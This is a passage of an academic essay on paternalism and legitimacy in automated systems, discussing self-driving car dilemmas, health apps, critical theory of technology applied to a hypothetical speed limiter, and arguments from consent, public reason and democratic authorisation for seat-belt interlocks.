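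Millar extends the argument to cars with another invented case. Steve's self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out and trips in front of it. The car cannot stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. Millar thinks Steve, rather than the manufacturer, should decide beforehand through a setting, because Steve's life is at stake. Steve may feel morally obliged to risk his life for a child, and a car that protected him regardless would override his conscience for his own good.

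But the child's life is at stake too, and the same setting would let a less generous driver tell his car to run the child over. A human proxy's authority comes from the patient's authority over his or her own treatment, which doesn't extend to the treatment of other patients. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) argue in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* that such settings would distribute risk in public space, and that drivers' combined preferences might systematically penalise cyclists, the elderly or ethnic minorities, who would have had no influence over them. Their argument suggests leaving the decision to a parliament or some other body that represents everyone.

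Millar also holds that leaving Steve out of the decision is always paternalistic, whatever the car does. But if engineers program the car to spare the child, they are not acting for Steve's good, so leaving him out isn't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition.

The proxy argument still applies to some of a car's decisions. If drivers want to take on more risk to protect others, a manufacturer has little reason to stop them, at least when they are alone in the car, but drivers have no similar claim to shift risk onto other people. Most emergency braking raises no moral disagreement among drivers, because almost all of them want to avoid hitting the vehicle in front.

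### Three kinds of autonomy in driving

Control over the pedals is only one way of running one's own life. Santoni de Sio and Fossa, building on a 2020 report by experts for the European Commission, distinguish three kinds of autonomy that automated driving can affect:

- making one's own driving decisions, such as when to overtake and how fast to go;
- being free to pursue a good life by travelling;
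- having an influence on transport policy.

Automation can restrict the decisions drivers make. Santoni de Sio and Fossa give the example of a speed control that the driver could not override even in an emergency. They also point out that driving expresses moral attitudes, for instance in how much room a driver leaves for a cyclist, so a system that takes over a manoeuvre also takes some moral decisions away from the driver.

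Delegating a task can also support autonomy. A self-driving car could let people who cannot drive because of disability or old age travel alone, which would make it easier to work, see friends and get medical care. Others could use the travelling time as they liked, or live further from their jobs. These benefits depend on a high degree of automation, since someone who cannot drive is usually poorly suited to supervise a car that might need help. Driver assistance offers smaller benefits. A driver who sets a speed limiter no longer has to keep checking the speedometer, and gives up only some control over the accelerator, which she did not want.

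Different kinds of autonomy can therefore call for opposite designs. Systems that share control better protect people's driving decisions, while systems that need no driver give people more freedom to travel. Santoni de Sio and Fossa do not claim to have resolved this conflict, and they add that some people value driving for its own sake. Delegation can also weaken the abilities that autonomy depends on. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, mentions endoscopists whose skill in assessing cancer declined after they worked with artificial intelligence. A driver whose car brakes for her once in several years is unlikely to lose much skill, but one who leaves most of the steering and speed control to the car might.

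Influence on policy matters because policy determines which choices drivers are offered. Santoni de Sio and Fossa borrow an example from David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology, about road planners who asked citizens which route a new road should take but not whether they needed the road. A driver who can choose between early and late collision warnings is in much the same position.

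### Whose idea of health?

Health is much harder to define than a collision. Kühler discusses apps that use artificial intelligence to analyse a person's health data and then steer that person towards healthier behaviour, for example by leaving certain foods out of suggested recipes. Kühler argues that because these apps choose their own means of influencing people, the apps themselves act paternalistically. Software has no intentions, so Kühler loosens Dworkin's definition of paternalism to cover software that pursues a goal as if it had a notion of the user's good. Kühler compares such an app to an older child whose parents have told them to look after a younger one, since the older child does the interfering even though the parents gave the order.

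The comparison with an older child is weaker than it looks, because an older child can explain and defend what they did. Kühler accepts that an app cannot justify the idea of health it uses, since its programmers supplied it. Spiekermann and Pallas took a sounder approach by looking for the "patrons" behind the machine, whom they identified as engineers, marketers and regulators. Calling the app paternalistic is harmless as long as people still hold its makers responsible for it.

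Kühler's worry about the content of that idea is more serious. Health is only one part of a good life, and people weigh it differently against the rest. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they extended life, not by the quality of that life. A patient who would give up some months of life for more comfort would get a ranking that reflected someone else's priorities. In the interviews for *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, one user of health apps disliked having "too many orders", while others described "blind trust" in them. An app's makers would probably hear from the first user, but users who trust the app blindly are more exposed to a mistaken idea of what is good for them.

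### The case for paternalism by design

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, among the best-known defenders of paternalism, argue that designers cannot avoid influencing people, because any way of arranging options makes people more likely to choose some of them. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. They call such an influence a nudge. Engineers are in a similar position, since emergency braking has to start at some distance from an obstacle and a new car has to leave the factory with it switched on or off.

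This is a good argument for sensible defaults, but it does not justify most overrides. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as forbidding no options. An engineer must choose a braking distance, but she need not remove the driver's means of cancelling or hide the setting. Nudges are also harder to defend when people cannot see them. Software can arrange the options differently for each person, whereas everyone in a cafeteria sees the same shelf. Hofmann quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who calls this kind of personalised nudge a "hypernudge" and describes it as "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent".

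Another defence is that many people want protection from their own lapses, because they know that they get tired and distracted and give too much weight to present convenience. This defence is very strong for emergency braking, since no driver intends to overlook a lorry. It is weaker when somebody else has to decide what counts as a lapse. Mill thought that a person's own way of life is best because it is his own. If being respected as someone who makes his own decisions is part of wellbeing, an override does him some harm even when it works. It can do him much more harm when it misfires, as Joanna Peyrache's account suggests.

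People may also agree in advance to being overruled. If they really have agreed, the override is not paternalism on Dworkin's definition, which requires a lack of consent. Some philosophers go further and defend paternalism that everyone would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives. On this view, we might all accept compulsory seat belts because we know how we discount the future. Pope rejects consent-based arguments for hard paternalism. Hypothetical agreement is at best evidence that a rule is reasonable, and a motorcyclist who prefers to ride without a helmet has not actually agreed to wear one.

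Actual consent is often limited too. Kühler argues that installing a health app does not mean consenting to each way it influences the user, especially ways the user knows nothing about. We might let a friend give us advice and still object if the friend hid good options from us. Buying a car is even weaker evidence of what the driver accepts if every new model comes with the same system and, as in Paris, the manual does not give the system's precise limits.

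Patients may withdraw consent to medical treatment at any time, even if it was well informed. Jane agreed to her defibrillator when she was otherwise healthy, but that doesn't permit anyone to keep shocking her once she is dying and wants it to stop. In other cases the earlier agreement should take precedence. A man who asks his friends to take his car keys if he gets drunk wants them to ignore his later objections, and they are right to do so because drink has impaired his judgment. A sober driver who deliberately cancels an intervention has no such impairment, so the decision to cancel should normally stand if only the driver is at risk.

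## What does critical theory say about control through technology?

People's consent to being overruled means less if their society has already determined what they find reasonable. A driver may accept a device that can overrule him because it works and because refusing it would look silly, without ever asking whether he wants it. In debates about paternalism, people usually ask whether a particular override benefits the person enough to justify it. Critical theorists examine the standards people use to answer that question and who gains when everyone shares them.

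Critical theory began in the 1930s among philosophers and social scientists at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. This Frankfurt School took from Marx the aim of freeing people from domination, meaning the lasting power of some people over others. Its members added that domination can rest on forms of reasoning that a whole society accepts, rather than on force or lies. *Mediation is Message*, by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, describes a "paradox of rationality", in which technology and domination have progressed together. A machine can work well, and its makers can defend it with sound figures, while it also keeps some people in charge of others. The school still hoped to use reason to criticise what people had done in its name.

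Three critical theorists disagree about what makes control through technology a problem, and a hypothetical case can show how they differ. Suppose a committee of engineers and officials has designed a speed limiter that every new car must have. A camera reads the speed signs, and the accelerator stops responding at the limit. Drivers can still go faster by pushing the pedal to the floor, but the limiter comes back on every time the car starts. The committee tested the device thoroughly but never asked drivers, cyclists or residents what they wanted from it.

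### When obedience is reasonable

Herbert Marcuse, a member of the original school, wrote *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941) in exile in America. He starts from an ideal of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the individual who works out for himself how to live and criticises whatever in society falls short of his conclusions. Large mechanised firms later drove out weaker competitors, and most people came to make their living by performing well at tasks set by others. In Marcuse's view, this also changed what people meant by reason. Someone who reasons in the newer way, which he calls technological rationality, looks for the most efficient means to a goal he did not choose. He judges good sense by what keeps "the apparatus" running, Marcuse's term for industry with its machines and organisation.

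Marcuse's example is a motorist on a long trip who picks his route from a highway map. Signs direct him and even prompt him to notice the scenery, and someone has built a parking space where the view is best. Advertisements tell him when to stop for a drink. Marcuse accepts that these arrangements serve the man's comfort and safety, and does not think anyone is cheating him. Others have done his thinking for him, "perhaps for the better". Marcuse writes of the whole mechanism that "he will fare best who follows its directions", and that anyone who insisted on his freedom of action would become a crank.

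The example of the motorist shows why Marcuse worries more about good reasons to obey than about bad ones. People can defy a bully's order, but correct advice is much harder to defy. Marcuse quotes Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", who promised to replace "the rule of force and opinion" in factories with "the government of fact and law". Under Taylor's scheme, a worker who objected to an instruction would have to dispute a finding rather than a foreman's opinion.

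Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, extends the argument to a rich consumer society, where he sees "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". People there have plenty of options, but he thinks their freedom depends less on the number of options than on what they can choose and what they do choose. Many of their wants are what he calls false needs, which powerful interests have planted in them and which perpetuate toil and injustice, even though satisfying them can be very pleasant. Marcuse also writes that people who once depended on a master or a lord now depend on the "objective order of things", which is presumably harder to rebel against.

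Marcuse would expect most drivers to like the speed limiter because it would save them fines and let them stop watching the speedometer. After some years, though, careful driving might come to mean accepting the limiter. If a driver asked why manufacturers build cars for 200 km/h and then restrain them, or why she has to drive so far to work, her questions would seem irrelevant.

### Technical and practical questions

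Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's next generation, answered Marcuse in a 1968 essay, *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. He covered the same themes in a lecture in Yugoslavia, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies* (Habermas, 1968). He distinguishes technical questions, about the best means to a given goal, from practical questions, about whether to accept a norm for living together ("practical" in the older philosophical sense, concerning right conduct). Experts can answer technical questions, but practical ones need discussion among the people who will live under the norm.

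Habermas thinks that modern governments treat practical questions as technical ones. From the late nineteenth century, states increasingly intervened to keep the economy stable, and politics became largely a matter of preventing breakdowns. This is a technical task that does not depend on public debate, and debate might even hinder it by raising doubts about the framework within which the experts work. Meanwhile, science and industry became so closely linked that economic growth seemed to depend on technical progress that followed its own laws. It then became plausible that governments should simply do what this progress required. Citizens receive income and leisure and occasionally vote on which leaders will manage things, but they lose their share in decisions about how to live.

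Habermas calls this outlook technocratic consciousness, and he finds it harder to escape than older ideologies. Those ideologies contained some picture of a just society, however false, that critics could compare with reality. Technocrats promise only that things will work, and they often keep that promise.

The committee's report on the limiter would be full of technical answers, such as how reliably the camera reads a wet sign and how many collisions the device prevents, and they may all be right. But the committee also decided, without saying so, how much time and freedom drivers should give up to spare other people a risk, and whether the driver or the machine should judge the exceptions. Habermas would call these practical questions and want the public to argue about them before anyone decided them. He later developed this concern with public argument into his discourse theory, which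 offers a test of when rules are legitimate.

### The technical code

Habermas would send the limiter back to the public for debate. Feenberg, who wrote his doctorate under Marcuse, would also examine its design. In *Democratic Rationalization*, he draws on sociologists of technology, who found that there is usually more than one workable design. The high front wheel of some early bicycles made them fast and suited sportsmen, while wheels of equal size were safer and suited people who needed transport. Both designs were in use for years, and the high wheel looks like a clumsy step towards the modern bicycle only in hindsight. Social interests and values help to decide which design wins. Engineers then build the result into standards and specifications, and Feenberg calls this the technical code.

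His most telling example is the steamboat boiler. American steamboats of the early nineteenth century often blew up because their boilers had weakened with age or crews pushed them too hard. After several deadly accidents in 1816, Philadelphia consulted experts on safer boilers. In 1837 the Franklin Institute gave Congress a detailed report with recommendations. Boilermakers and steamboat owners resisted, and Congress passed effective laws only in 1852. By then 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents. Thicker walls and safety valves sharply reduced the accident rate.

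Engineers knew how to build safer boilers well before the law required them, but the country had not decided how much safety passengers should have. Reaching that decision took a long political struggle. People now regard a thick wall as part of what a boiler is, rather than an expensive extra, and a manufacturer who thins it to save money commits a crime.

Feenberg also explains why designs so often suit the people in charge. *Comments* (Feenberg, 2008) uses the term operational autonomy for the independence that leaders gain from their subordinates through systems that look neutral but centralise control. Leaders with this independence also choose the next machines and procedures, and they can choose ones that preserve it. The limiter's manufacturer would have considerable operational autonomy if it alone could change the software and read the records that show when the camera was wrong.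 This could happen without anyone at the company wanting power over drivers, because keeping the software and the records in one place is convenient, and the next model would be built on the same arrangement.

However, control from above is never complete. Even in tightly organised work, people keep some room to do things the planners did not foresee, which Feenberg calls their margin of maneuver. He uses the term democratic rationalization for cases where people low in a system get a technology to serve interests it had left out. He means the term as a challenge to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought a more rationally organised society meant more bureaucracy and control.

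France's Minitel is an example of this. The French telephone company planned it as an information service that would give subscribers access to databases. The company feared that they would reject anything resembling office equipment, so it made the terminal look like a telephone accessory. Some users concluded that they ought to be able to talk to each other on it, and many came to use it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, companionship and sex.

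Applying Feenberg's approach to the limiter means asking where each feature came from. The limiter turns back on at every start, although a version that saved the driver's choice would also work. It follows the signs and does not account for ice on the road. The committee may have had good reasons for both features, but other people could have decided differently, and drivers or residents can press for another version. The driver in Perry and Ammari's study who kept reporting faults from his gravel road may have done this in a small way.

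### Three different remedies

Parliament might take up the limiter and, after long public hearings, pass the committee's design unchanged. Habermas's objection would then mostly no longer apply, provided that the people affected had a real chance to argue about the rule. Feenberg would want to know whether people at the hearings could discuss the details of the design or could only vote on a finished product. Marcuse might not be reassured at all. If everyone at the hearings assumed that people must drive long distances every day, they would only have discussed "alternative policies within the status quo".

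Now suppose no debate takes place, but the manufacturer gives in to complaints and lets owners change how the limiter behaves. Feenberg would probably see some progress in this. Habermas would see little, because drivers adjusting their own cars are making private choices, and pedestrians still have no voice in the rule. For Marcuse, having more settings to choose from is not the same as being free. A reformer who follows Habermas will therefore focus on the public hearing, and one who follows Feenberg will focus on the specification. It is much less clear what a follower of Marcuse should do.

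### Is there a way out?

Critics complain that Marcuse describes a form of control that people cannot escape, and his discussion of false needs gives them some grounds. He says that individuals must decide for themselves which of their needs are false, but that they can give their own answer only when they are free from manipulation. He also denies that any tribunal may justly decide for them. People therefore cannot free themselves until they recognise their condition, but their comforts keep them from recognising it, and nobody else is in a position to act for them. Marcuse's refusal to appoint a tribunal still does him credit, since a theory that declares people's wants false could easily justify overruling them on a scale no soft paternalist would accept.

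The complaint is too strong for Marcuse's work as a whole. In 1941 he held that technology can promote liberty as well as authoritarian rule, and that a democratically controlled public administration could protect people from special interests. Even in 1964 he wrote that the political trend could be reversed, because the machine's power is only the stored-up power of human beings. Kirkpatrick (2020), in *Technical politics*, notes that Marcuse also placed hope in educated young people who might refuse the roles waiting for them. Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, finds two lines of thought in Marcuse. In the first, capitalism has adapted technology to its own purposes, so a different society could put it to better use. In the second, technical reason serves domination by nature, so redesigning a speed limiter would not help.

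A more serious weakness is that almost nothing could count against Marcuse's theory. The French drivers' legal complaint about phantom braking looks like evidence against the idea that protest has come to seem irrational. A follower of Marcuse could reply that these drivers object to brakes that malfunction, not to cars that brake for them, so they accept the apparatus's standard even when they protest. That may well be true. But if both contentment and complaint confirm the theory, it is more useful for raising questions about drivers than for describing them.

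### Values inside the engineering

Critics of Habermas say that he is not critical enough of technology. He argued against Marcuse that technology is a project of the whole human species, not of one kind of society. In his view, people in any age would want tools that extend what their bodies can do, such as glasses and hammers. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas’ Early Social Theory*, sets out Feenberg's objection that if technology expresses only a general human interest in controlling the environment, it is neutral, and critics cannot find any particular group's interests in it. Cressman, in *The Necessity of Critique*, thinks that Habermas's influence led many critical theorists to stop treating technology as political.

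The limiter supports Feenberg here. Sometimes its camera image doesn't show whether a sign applies to the motorway or to the exit road beside it, so the engineers have to decide which limit the car should follow. Using the lower limit will occasionally slow a car in fast traffic, while using the higher one will let some drivers speed down the exit road. Measurements can show how often each mistake happens, but not which is worse. Engineers make that judgment as part of what looks like a purely technical job, so parliament would miss it if it debated only the goal and left the engineering to them.

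Oraldi partly defends Habermas. On this reading, Habermas's mistake was to equate technology with technical rationality, the reasoning that fits means to ends. If the two are kept separate, one can accept that people have always wanted tools and still look for profit or bias in a particular tool. This seems right, since every driver wants good brakes, but that does not make any one company's brakes neutral. Habermas's main distinction also still holds. Choosing between the camera's two mistakes is a practical question in his sense, and the public can discuss it once someone points it out.

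### Which users should win?

Feenberg gives users a way to act, but users want different things. Suppose village residents get the limiter changed so that it applies a temporary limit outside their school, while a drivers' club publishes a trick for blinding the camera. Neither group had a say in the design, and both have changed what the limiter does. In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, the philosopher Gerald Doppelt argues that Feenberg lacks the ethical resources to determine when such challenges advance democratic ideals. Doppelt thinks Feenberg cannot even justify democratising technical decisions.

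Graeme Kirkpatrick, a sympathetic critic, similarly argues in *Transforming dystopia with democracy* (2017) that an outmoded picture of technological culture still influences Feenberg, even though Feenberg has rejected it as dystopian. If a single oppressive kind of reason ruled all design, letting outsiders take part would almost always be a gain. Kirkpatrick's 2020 book describes a digital era in which people everywhere customise devices and networks to suit themselves. He thinks that appealing to democratisation alone is no longer the best way to oppose those who dominate design, and that critics must bring in other values. For example, a carmaker could invite its customers to help design the limiter and still produce one that endangers cyclists.

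Feenberg had conceded part of this in 2008, when he replied to the philosopher Hans Radder. Radder had asked which values should guide technical change, and wanted technologies that support an ethically desirable way of life. Feenberg answered that his account of how technologies combine function with social meaning is "an analytic tool and so cannot do the work of a normative theory". The account is meant to open technology to moral judgment by showing that technology is not neutral, and he thought that he and Radder agreed on the values themselves. Feenberg's later essay *Critical Constructivism* can be read as answering the objection that his picture is outmoded. He writes that the internet once improved public debate, but that a few large corporations now control it. If he is right, customising has done little to loosen control from above.

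This is a better reply to the charge of being out of date than to the charge about values. Feenberg also admits that centralised systems "deliver the goods", so critics can no longer argue that these systems make society poor and must object on purely normative grounds. He therefore needs a normative basis for his criticism, which his analytic tool cannot supply.

His definition of democratic rationalization does suggest a partial test. A change qualifies if it widens the range of interests a technology serves to include those of people the design had excluded. The villagers' change passes because it protects children whom the committee had overlooked. The drivers' trick fails if it only lets them pass a risk on to others. But the design may have excluded both a driver whom the limiter holds back by mistake and a child crossing the road, and the test cannot settle whose claim is stronger.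 That requires returning to ethical arguments about risk to oneself and risk to others.

Feenberg has also answered a critic on the left, Tyler Veak. Feenberg's *Do We Need a Critical Theory of Technology?* summarises Veak as arguing that struggles over particular technologies leave the world market untouched, and that the market turns everything into consumer capitalism. In 2008 Feenberg doubted that more democratic management would end capitalist control, but he valued partial gains anyway. His position is sensible for anyone who wants to improve a particular technology, such as a speed limiter, without waiting for the economic system to change.

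### When an override saves lives

Suppose the limiter sharply reduces road deaths and nobody disputes the figures. Marcuse could consistently accept this. He says throughout that the apparatus brings real benefits, and he holds that the needs for food, clothing and housing have an unqualified claim to satisfaction, so he could hardly deny the same claim to the need to stay alive. But his theory gives little help to someone deciding whether the limiter should be compulsory.

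Habermas would treat the number of lives saved as a technical finding that is relevant to a practical question but does not answer it. Lower speed limits on every road would presumably save more lives, and a society has to decide how far to go. There is less to discuss when nobody disputes the goal, as when a car brakes for a lorry its driver has not seen. Even then, people can disagree about how many false activations are acceptable and who should bear the harm they cause.

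Feenberg's example of steamboat boilers is the most instructive comparison because a compulsory safety measure saved lives. A safety valve is a simple kind of override, since it releases steam when the crew would rather keep the pressure up. Growing numbers of passengers had kept travelling on the dangerous boats, and the owners took this as a sign of confidence. But politicians won votes by demanding safety, and Feenberg sides with them. His theory does not require the person at the controls to make the final decision.

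He also uses the boilers to argue that safety doesn't always require sacrificing something else. A clever design can serve several interests at once, and once a standard is in force, people soon stop thinking of it as a cost. This is a fair account of boilers, but design cannot resolve some conflicts. If a driver wants to go through a village at 100 km/h and the residents want traffic to go slower, even a good speed limiter cannot satisfy both.

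Feenberg finds it reassuring that people forget such disputes once a standard has settled them. Marcuse would find it worrying, because people don't think to question an arrangement they don't remember choosing. Forgetting has done little harm with boilers, since a thick wall protects everyone on board and takes no decision away from the passengers. But a speed limiter overrules drivers every day, sometimes by mistake, so they need some way to reopen the decision long after the experts have made it.

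## What would give a system the right to decide for its users?

A driver who wants to reopen a decision that experts made years ago may doubt that they decided well, and may also doubt that the decision was theirs to make. The second doubt is about legitimacy, the right of whoever controls a system to make decisions for others. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions have mostly neglected it. There is a large literature on how a company can score people fairly, but much less on what gives the company the right to score them at all.

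Software has no rights, so the right to decide for users belongs to people. Stone and Mittelstadt count both the people who use a system and the firms that design it as decision-makers, so several parties may have to justify their power over the same driver.

### Being right and having the right

Stone and Mittelstadt ask the reader to imagine a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. Even if you have an excellent record as an investor, care about your friend, and would manage the money better, you have no right to take over the accounts.

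A seat-belt interlock stops a car from starting until everyone in it has fastened their belt. Imagine that a carmaker adds one, through an overnight software update, to cars it has already sold. The sensors are almost always accurate, the device treats all owners alike, injuries fall, and most owners say in a survey that they are glad of it. An owner who objects can accept all this and still ask what gives the company the right to decide for her. The fact that the law already requires seat belts is a weak answer, because a law does not give everyone the right to enforce it. Speeding is also illegal, for example, but that does not allow a driver's neighbour to take away her keys.

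Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish who may hold power from how they should use it and what they may use it for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how people use power, safety is a purpose they may use it for, and legitimacy concerns who may hold it. Even when people use power well and for good purposes, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that "a residual moral complaint" remains, because one person is still deciding for another who is supposed to be an equal.

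They do think that results matter. Apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, but it was justified in enforcing its law against murder. By the same reasoning, emergency braking that nobody authorised might be justified when a pedestrian steps into the road.

Many social scientists, following Max Weber, use "legitimate" in a different sense, for any institution that the public believes is legitimate. That belief can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen before the company's misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies keep the workings secret. Public acceptance still matters in practice, because a company that loses it may have to change what it does.

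### How companies make their case

Companies therefore have good reason to seek acceptance, whether or not they have legitimacy. In *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems*, Doerfler and Stark examined how Cerence, Affectiva and Smart Eye do so. These companies develop systems that infer a driver's mood or attentiveness from signs such as facial expression, tone of voice and heart rate, so that the car can respond. Doerfler and Stark read eleven patents, ten technical papers, investor documents and advertising. They sorted the companies' justifications into appeals to authority or custom, to moral values, to usefulness, and to stories with a moral.

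The companies' most common justification was safety. Smart Eye states in its material that someone dies in traffic every 24 seconds. The companies present dangerous roads as a given and offer technology as the answer. In one patent, Cerence proposes that the car tell jokes to a sleepy driver, and Doerfler and Stark found no suggestion anywhere that some people should not be driving at the time. The next most common theme was personalisation, such as adjusting the seats and lighting to the driver's mood. For businesses with vehicle fleets, the companies stressed productivity.

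The companies also cited the size of their data to support their claims of accuracy; Smart Eye's data included 12 million videos of faces. But the companies relied on a contested theory that people everywhere express the same basic emotions in the same way.

Doerfler and Stark, who are critics of this technology, studied what companies claim about it, not how the systems perform or whether drivers believe the claims. The companies' reasons are safety, comfort, productivity and accuracy, which all concern how well a system works or what it achieves. Even if every claim were true, it would not follow that anyone had given these companies the right to watch a driver's face and act on what they see.

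### Did the users agree?

Consent is the most familiar way to give someone the right to decide for others. People should be free to run their own lives, and power that others impose on them restricts that freedom. But if they choose to hand over some control because they think it serves them, whoever exercises that control is carrying out their choice.

Consent counts only if it is informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent to automated systems is often neither. Nobody can consent to a system they have never heard of. Even if companies disclosed everything, some people could not or would not learn enough about a complex model to make a considered decision.

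Voluntary consent also requires a reasonable alternative. A defendant whose court uses software to predict reoffending cannot choose a different one. A parent may find a school that does not use an algorithm for admissions, but it may be too far away. Poor and marginalised people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to be subject to systems they never validly consented to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent works, at best, for low-stakes systems that people can easily do without.

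They set a rather high standard for being informed. Patients can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding its chemistry, and a driver could consent to emergency braking if she knew when it acts, how often it errs and how to cancel it. A harder problem is that a driver cannot consent for other road users, such as the people in the car that ran into Joanna Peyrache's Peugeot.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

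The philosopher John Rawls argued that because reasonable people will always disagree about religion, morality and how to live, it would be wrong to rule them on grounds they could reasonably reject. Under his theory of public reason, those in power must be able to justify the basic rules with reasons, such as equal rights or uncontroversial science, that all reasonable citizens could accept, whether or not they actually do. Reuben Binns has proposed that the same kind of reasons could settle disputes between people and those who make automated decisions about them.

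This would exclude some overrides. *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology* (Brey, 2006) describes a hypothetical car in a fundamentalist country that starts only if its camera detects a male driver. No government could justify that device to citizens who do not share its religion.

Public reason is much less useful for choosing between designs that are all defensible. Rawls meant it for the essentials of a constitution, where Stone and Mittelstadt think people share enough ground to reach an answer. Designers face narrower questions. For example, a court that uses software to predict reoffending has to decide how many harmless people it may detain to keep one dangerous person from going free. Reasonable people weigh public safety and the damage done by prison differently, and no shared principle settles the disagreement. The same is true of how many false activations are acceptable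 to prevent one collision.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. Some systems may be important enough to belong to the basic structure of society, which Rawls's theory was meant to address. Some groups, such as members of a profession, may also share enough beliefs to settle narrower questions.

### Agreement in free discussion

Habermas wanted the people affected to do the reasoning themselves. Under his discourse test, a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a free discussion. Anyone with something to contribute may take part, question any claim and propose alternatives. Participants must speak sincerely and let only the better argument sway them, not threats or money. Habermas argued that anyone who seriously claims a rule is right implies that they could defend it to the people who must live under it. If some of those people never had the chance to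 reply, nobody has properly tested the claim.

The test includes the cyclists and pedestrians whom a driver's consent leaves out. But no one could hold such a discussion with everybody a car might affect, so someone has to guess what those people would have agreed to, and the guess may reflect that person's own views. Stone and Mittelstadt's objection to public reason also applies here, since people could discuss false activations honestly for years and still disagree. Habermas accepts fair compromises and majority votes in such cases, as long as the losing side can reopen the argument.

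The test is more useful for finding faults in a procedure than for certifying a result. A regulator could use it to notice that a consultation on emergency braking had included carmakers and insurers but not cyclists, or had never covered whether drivers should be able to cancel the braking.

### Authorisation by vote

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. The argument is that power is objectionable when some people make the rules and others only obey. Restriction alone is not enough to make it objectionable, because people who live together will always need some rules that restrict them. If everyone has equal influence over a decision, even those who lose the vote are not subordinate to anyone. The great advantage of this argument over the discourse test is that it does not require people to agree in the end.

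A population of millions cannot vote on every system, but it can elect representatives. Stone and Mittelstadt adopt the philosopher Niko Kolodny's idea that voters should also influence what their representatives do in office and be able to contest it. Differences in wealth and education make real influence unequal, so an actual democracy can give a system only partial legitimacy.

Another objection is that voters and politicians know too little about engineering. Stone and Mittelstadt compare automated systems with insurance. Parliaments and regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer needs and what counts as discrimination, and insurers set each premium within those limits. Public bodies could likewise set limits for automated systems and leave the technical choices to experts.

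The comparison is helpful, but technical choices can also determine who bears a risk, as the hypothetical speed limiter showed. A parliament that requires emergency braking would therefore also have to limit false activations, or at least make companies publish how often they happen.

### Can good results earn the right to decide?

Some philosophers reject the sharp line between deciding well and having the right to decide. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people would do better, by their own reasons, to follow it than to rely on their own judgment. On this view, there is a strong case for letting emergency braking override the driver, because nearly every driver wants to avoid the collision. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, illustrate this kind of authority with a wildlife guide who tells tourists when to stop taking photographs and leave the animals.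 But the tourists chose to join the tour, so the guide's authority may come as much from their consent as from the guide's knowledge.

Rubel and colleagues combine this idea with democracy. A policy can gain legitimacy from a democratic process, or from being a good policy that people have sound reasons to believe is good. The stronger the evidence that a policy is good, the less its legitimacy depends on votes. Both sources of legitimacy require people to use their own judgment, so good results alone cannot justify a system that its makers keep hidden.

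The evidence must also concern the system's actual use. When police in Santa Cruz, California, tried PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, burglaries that July were 27% lower than a year earlier. A single drop like that is weak evidence even for using the software to predict burglaries, and it is no evidence for using predictive methods to decide where to send helicopters, as police in Los Angeles did. Carmakers could make the same mistake if they justified interlocks with the evidence that seat belts save lives. That evidence is excellent, but it doesn't show that drivers will put up with a car that won't start until they buckle up.

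Rubel and colleagues apply a broader moral test to particular systems. They ask whether everyone subject to a system could reasonably endorse the principles behind it. They consider whether the system is reliable, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some groups more than others. One American system rated an art teacher and a physical education teacher on their schools' test results in other subjects, which neither teacher could reasonably endorse. One lost a chance of tenure and the other lost a bonus.

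Hill, in *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, replies that respect for autonomy adds nothing to these verdicts, since someone who cares only about consequences would also condemn a system that rates teachers on subjects they do not teach. Hill is right about the teachers, because that system worked badly, but autonomy makes a difference when a system works well. Someone who cares only about consequences would find little wrong with the overnight interlock unless it caused resentment or distrust, but someone who values autonomy would object that the company changed the owners' cars without asking them.

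### One interlock, three versions

The right to impose an interlock depends a great deal on who is imposing it.

**A legislature requires the override.** Brey describes a US federal law in the mid-1970s that required new cars to have seat belt interlocks. Weight sensors detected which seats were occupied, and the engine would not start until everyone had buckled up. Many drivers had the device illegally removed, some went to court to defend their civil liberties, and the law did not last long.

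This version has the best claim of the three because it was democratically authorised. The public's dislike of it does not show that the government had no right to impose it, and Brey denies that majority opinion settles whether such a device is acceptable. Even its repeal counts in favour of the process, since people who objected could get the decision reversed.

Brey thinks anyone designing technology to steer behaviour should consider freedom, democracy and responsibility. A democratic government may restrict freedom for a greater good if milder measures have failed, but it should not violate basic rights such as freedom of movement. An interlock is a small restriction by this standard. Brey thinks machines threaten autonomy more when they decide larger matters, such as where people go.

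His concern about democracy is that engineers may decide what a device does before anyone else can discuss it. He wants designers to follow a procedure like lawmaking, one that considers real alternatives, hears opposing interests and gives an explanation non-experts can follow. The American interlock shows why the details need this scrutiny, since people could vote for more seat-belt use without accepting how the device worked. It could not distinguish a passenger from a heavy parcel, it often broke down, and drivers could defeat it by fastening the belts and stuffing them under the seat.

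Responsibility becomes unclear when a device takes a decision away from its user. If a faulty interlock strands a driver somewhere dangerous, the driver, the manufacturer and the government could blame one another. Brey advises settling who is responsible before the device goes into use.

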